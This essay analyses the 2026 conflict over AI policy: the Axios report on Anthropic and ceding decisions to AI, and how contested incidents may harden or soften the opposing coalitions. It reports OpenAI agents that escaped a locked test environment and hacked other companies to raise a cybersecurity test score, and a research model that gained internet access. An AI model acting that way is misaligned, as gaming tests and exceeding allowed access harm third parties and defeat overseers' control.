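A dispute in November 2026 shows how these problems combine. On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). People familiar with internal discussions said some employees had agreed that humanity would hand over authority safely, and in many cases should. Critics told Axios that this was a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.

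Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide, which came out in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trained its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

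Rival executives had already distanced themselves from this view without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender free will. He wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its report, which "speaks for itself", and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

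The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things:

| Position | Amodei's view |
| --- | --- |
| AI completes whole tasks, such as driving a car | Mixed, but "clearly desirable in many cases" |
| AI makes life-critical decisions | In February 2026, he wanted to turn these over |
| AI governs society | "A terrible idea" |
| Humans surrender their free will | "Absurd" to suggest he wants this |

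Someone can consistently hold all four views, as long as people decide which tasks to hand over and can take them back. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei also wrote that it might make sense to limit how far AI builds the next AI systems on its own. His critics may still be right that a society that hands over enough decisions won't be able to reverse them. But predicting that his views would lead to this doesn't show that he wants it to happen.

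Amodei and Altman say nearly the same thing in public about who should govern. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Castro suggests that the executives may differ less in practice than their rhetoric implies. Judging by their public statements, anyone who concluded from the story that one of them wants AI to rule and the other doesn't would be exaggerating their disagreement. Those statements are a weak benchmark, because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only the week before, and no chief executive in that position would want to defend an unpopular view about free will.

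Amodei's denial also doesn't settle what his employees think. Axios reported a view held by "some" of them, which could mean a dozen people or several hundred. Both he and Axios's sources could be telling the truth. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff could show what they think, if it included separate questions about tasks, life-critical decisions and government.

In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei also questions motives, accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without building their products any differently. He has a point about the products, since OpenAI is also building AI that does more and more work by itself. But Altman could sincerely believe in human control and think his products are compatible with it, which is roughly what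 Amodei says about his own.

This was mainly a quarrel between competitors, and both Altman and Amodei had called for more caution earlier in the year. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, brought it into the wider policy conflict by telling Axios that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that people don't always think it's good, though some do. Many people joined the AI safety coalition because they expect humans to lose control to AI and want to prevent it. It is easy to overlook the difference between expecting a handover and wanting one, and so to mistake these people for supporters of a handover.

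## Whether a contested AI event would harden the conflict

A contested event is an incident whose cause, seriousness or lesson the opposing coalitions dispute. If the devil shift works as Sabatier and his co-authors thought, such an event could worsen the conflict over AI policy even if it did little damage. Something close to a test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked other companies. People spent the rest of the year arguing about what to do. President Trump and his advisers hardened their positions, but Sam Altman of OpenAI moved towards the AI safety coalition, and Trump had dinner with one of his main opponents on the subject.

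### The argument and its evidence

The argument that an event would harden the conflict has five premises:

| Premise | Best evidence | How direct it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The coalitions dispute the event's cause, seriousness or lesson | Reactions to the AI incidents of 2026 | Direct |
| 2. Each side reads the event through its own beliefs | Research on biased assimilation | Direct, but not about AI incidents |
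| 3. Each side takes the other's reading for bad faith | Americans who overestimated opponents' dislike also suspected them of obstruction | Indirect |
| 4. The side that loses the policy response overrates its opponents' power | Losing and misperception went together in New York's fracking dispute | A correlation |
| 5. Contact and compromise decline | Watershed partnerships had less trust where there was a devil shift | A correlation that could run either way |

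People's beliefs affect how they interpret evidence, but often less than others assume. In the Howard Beach study, liberal and conservative students both guessed that their interpretations differed about four times as much as they really did. After an AI incident, the coalitions' honest interpretations might also be fairly close, while each assumes that ideology has distorted the other's judgment. Accusations of bad faith could then spread even if most people had judged the evidence reasonably well.

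The step from misperception to less contact is the least certain. Gronow and colleagues found that organisations overrated some opponents they dealt with regularly, and the Swedish carnivore committees met for years without clearly improving their members' views of each other. Losing such meetings may therefore do little harm.

The five premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have a 33 percent chance. But the first three, which would have a 51 percent chance, are enough to worsen the conflict by making each side think worse of the other's motives. An event therefore seems more likely to increase the malice dimension than the power dimension.

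To show that an event made opponents misjudge each other more, researchers would have to measure misperception before and after it. Smith-Walter and colleagues found no significant change in vilification by opponents of sanctuary cities after the 2015 killing in San Francisco, but they compared published texts, not private beliefs. More in Common surveyed beliefs after the attempted assassination of Trump in 2024, but without answers to the same question from shortly before, the survey can't show whether the shooting made Democrats misjudge Republicans more.

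### What the Swiss results predict

Fischer and colleagues found larger errors about opponents' power where there was more venue shopping, and larger errors about both power and disagreement in economic disputes between left and right. Campaigners have fought over AI policy in Congress, state legislatures, elections and local ballots, and lawsuits over state laws would add the courts, so each side should misjudge the other's power more. But AI policy is a new issue that doesn't obviously belong to the old left–right divide, which should reduce both kinds of error.

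The Swiss coefficients roughly indicate which effect would be larger. A left–right dispute adds 0.10 to the power gap, and each extra point of venue shopping adds 0.94. A new kind of issue that avoids the left–right divide would therefore lose that advantage if its venue-shopping score rose by 0.11, about half the difference between the highest and lowest Swiss scores. Venue shopping over AI policy in the United States, where there are 50 state legislatures to lobby, could easily rise by more than that.

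I wouldn't put much weight on this calculation, because the Swiss score really measured how many groups took part in preparing a bill. But the prediction is easy to test. Researchers could ask lobbyists in states with many AI bills and in states with few to rate each other's influence, and see where the ratings disagree most.

### Is AI becoming a left–right issue?

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026, Trump called the warnings about AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He put AI fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change. His adviser David Sacks had earlier described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials.

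About a week later, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser portrayed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose causes include AI risk, as a cultish fringe and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of its builders. Amodei has said he isn't a member.

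The divide is much less clear outside Trump's circle. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern, and they quote a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dangerous. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that the administration itself had quietly split over whether to rein in AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that opposition to data centres is bipartisan too. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

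AI seems to be becoming partisan among some national leaders, but not yet among most legislators or voters. That could still be enough to remove the advantage of a new issue, which depends on people not yet knowing who their adversaries are. Trump compares AI warnings with the Russia investigation, which gives his supporters adversaries they already know. A Republican who had never heard of Amodei in August could come to associate him in September with people she had distrusted for ten years.

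### The order of events in 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June | Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and calls for a global pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked at least two other companies |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 14 September | Trump attacks the warnings as a hoax |
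| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies agree a voluntary accord |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines legislation, which Sacks calls regulatory capture |

The agents in the July incident had escaped from a locked testing environment and were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the companies they hacked was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed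 it. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

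OpenAI's own September pause followed a separate incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the pause. The date of the incident is less certain, but if it happened before 12 September, it could have prompted Amodei's call. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates it to 2 September. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported on 26 September that it had happened the previous weekend. The later date fits the start of the pause much better, so the incident probably came too late to influence Amodei's essay or Trump's reaction to it.

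The accord of 29 September asked companies for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. It also allowed for the possibility that these steps would become law. Two months later, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can build better AI. One proposal was to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

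### Who moved and who hardened

Altman's change is the clearest, and he attributed it to the July incident. Axios had described him as a leading proponent of acceleration. He called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally", and later said companies might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

Brockman's position is more surprising, because he is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. A person can consistently want a single, light national rulebook for ordinary AI and a strict limit on superintelligence. Asking for a limit also carries little risk while Congress shows no sign of passing one. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

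The incident explains less about Amodei. He gave it as one of two reasons for his September proposal, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also pressing for action before the incident. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. Anthropic had also called for a pause that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By November, Amodei was calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable". If Axios described the June post accurately, Anthropic moved slightly towards its opponents on this point after the incident.

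It's also unclear how much the incident contributed to the open letter. Collecting signatures from more than 1,200 people at competing companies probably takes more than a week, so the organisers may have planned the letter before the disclosure.

Sacks barely changed his accusation. He had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, nine months before the incident, and he made the same charge against Amodei's plan in November 2026. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI.

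Trump's language became harsher, but the timing suggests that he was reacting to Amodei rather than to the hacking. His "hoax" posts came almost eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Amodei's essay, with midterm elections approaching. The hardening continued after the elections. In late November, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) accused Anthropic of a years-long campaign to amplify fears and rig the industry's rules.

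The AI safety coalition shows less sign of having hardened. In August, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom said in Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Freedman did not assume bad faith, but one comment isn't much evidence about the whole coalition.

The psyop claim is a good candidate for a devil shift about motives, if the people who suggested it believe it. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, which did some harm to its reputation, and the executives who then asked for regulation run companies that compete fiercely. The charge of regulatory capture is more reasonable. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan while businesses with many small custom models can't. Whether he is right depends mostly on which models a law would cover. A law requiring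 companies to wait before using a powerful model to build its successor would hardly affect a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists, but a law requiring them to assess every commercial release might.

#### Losing and contact

The premise about losing fits the events of 2026 poorly. No new federal law followed the incident, so the AI safety coalition was arguably the loser. Yet Sacks, whose side was getting the policy it wanted, was the one warning of a rich and well-organised enemy. He may have felt that he was losing anyway, since the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws and the heads of several AI companies were now asking for limits. If so, what matters is whether people think they are losing, and a researcher couldn't predict who will overrate whom just by checking which bills passed.

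Contact didn't decline either, at least among leaders. Earlier in the year, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because they thought Amodei was "a little too weird", according to Curi and Caputo. *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by 28 September he had been to a private White House dinner with the president. On 29 September he and Trump signed the accord, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes as Washington's response to the run of safety failures. So the incidents probably brought some opponents together.

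They still disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders. More contact evidently brought little compromise in its first two months.

### Why an event might bring the sides closer

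An event can change minds if the facts are hard to dispute. In July, news of the breach came from OpenAI, so people who think safety groups exaggerate couldn't easily dismiss it as those groups' propaganda. The next incident may be less clear. Suppose Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had tried to escape, but withheld the details for security reasons. Sacks and his allies would have only the word of a company they already accuse of fear-mongering, and I'd expect the dispute to be much worse.

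Shared danger can also give opponents a common interest. Competing companies have a reason to prevent an accident that would discredit all of them. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, even though the two governments are rivals in AI. But a danger can unite opponents only if they agree that it exists, because someone who thinks it is a hoax will see cooperation against it as a trick.

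Sometimes, though, distrust after an event is correct. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. Anyone who became more suspicious of OpenAI after reading that was learning from the evidence, so their suspicion was not a devil shift.

Amodei's critics also have reasonable grounds for suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission.

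In answer to Sacks's question, a company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone and still race without one. Suppose two companies would each get 3 points if both slowed down and 2 if both raced, but a company that slowed alone would get 0 while its rival got 4. Each would race without a rule, but both would be better off with a rule that slowed them both. Asking for the rule while racing doesn't show whether a company is sincere, though, because one that wanted to handicap smaller competitors would ask for the same thing.

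Costly actions are better evidence. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for about eleven days. These steps make it harder to believe that the fear is only a performance, though both companies may also have wanted to avoid another embarrassing accident.

### What might help

**Agreement on the facts of an incident** would help with disputes about its causes. Weible and Nohrstedt's learning hypothesis suggests that coalitions learn from each other more easily when they accept the same data. Some of the fact-finding has begun. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July incident, and OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But much of the argument in 2026 was about what lesson to draw from the incident, and better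 facts don't settle that. Amodei acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

It might work better for both coalitions to agree beforehand on how to interpret an event. They could state publicly, for example, what kind of incident would justify mandatory testing, or what record of safe operation would justify removing it. Someone who later changed the standard would at least have to explain why. This is untested, and the forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 looked for events that would change their minds, but their views did not move much closer together.

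**Choosing investigators both sides trust** would probably help more than adding detail to the report. In Druckman's experiment, a short challenge removed most of the benefit of an accurate correction. A coalition could do the same to an incident report by questioning who wrote it, and people who believe in a Doomer Industrial Complex may well count METR as part of it. One solution, borrowed from arbitration, would be for each coalition to pick an investigator and for those two to choose a third. Leach and Sabatier found that trust depended on a fair and legitimate process, which gives this idea some indirect support.

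The investigators would also need power. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as his model, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company can ignore the reports of an evaluator who works inside it by invitation, or withdraw the invitation.

A forum with the power to make binding decisions seems the most promising remedy, though the evidence comes from a very different kind of dispute. People at Lake Tahoe came to see each other more accurately after they negotiated a binding plan, while members of Swedish committees without the final say showed no clear improvement. The White House accord looks more like the Swedish committees. Trump called it "morally binding", companies can leave it, and the signatories didn't include the campaign groups and state legislators involved in much of the conflict.

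A forum that drafted federal legislation would give the two sides something to trade. If Leading the Future cares most about overriding state laws, and safety groups care most about duties for the most advanced models, a national law that overrode state laws and set strict duties for those models could satisfy both better than a compromise on each point. Safety groups would reasonably worry about weak enforcement of the new law, so they would probably want the state laws to return automatically if enforcement was weak.

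The main obstacle is that either side can leave. Leach and Sabatier found less trust where people had other venues, and American AI campaigners have plenty. A group that expects to win in California or at the next election has little reason to concede anything in Washington.

Accurate information about opponents' views is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. In most experiments the effect was small and faded within a week or two, but that might be long enough if the information came just before a negotiation. A mediator could survey both coalitions confidentially and show negotiators the results on the morning they meet, when a more accurate guess about what the other side would accept could affect an offer. Publishing the survey months earlier would give each side's fundraisers time to cast doubt on it.
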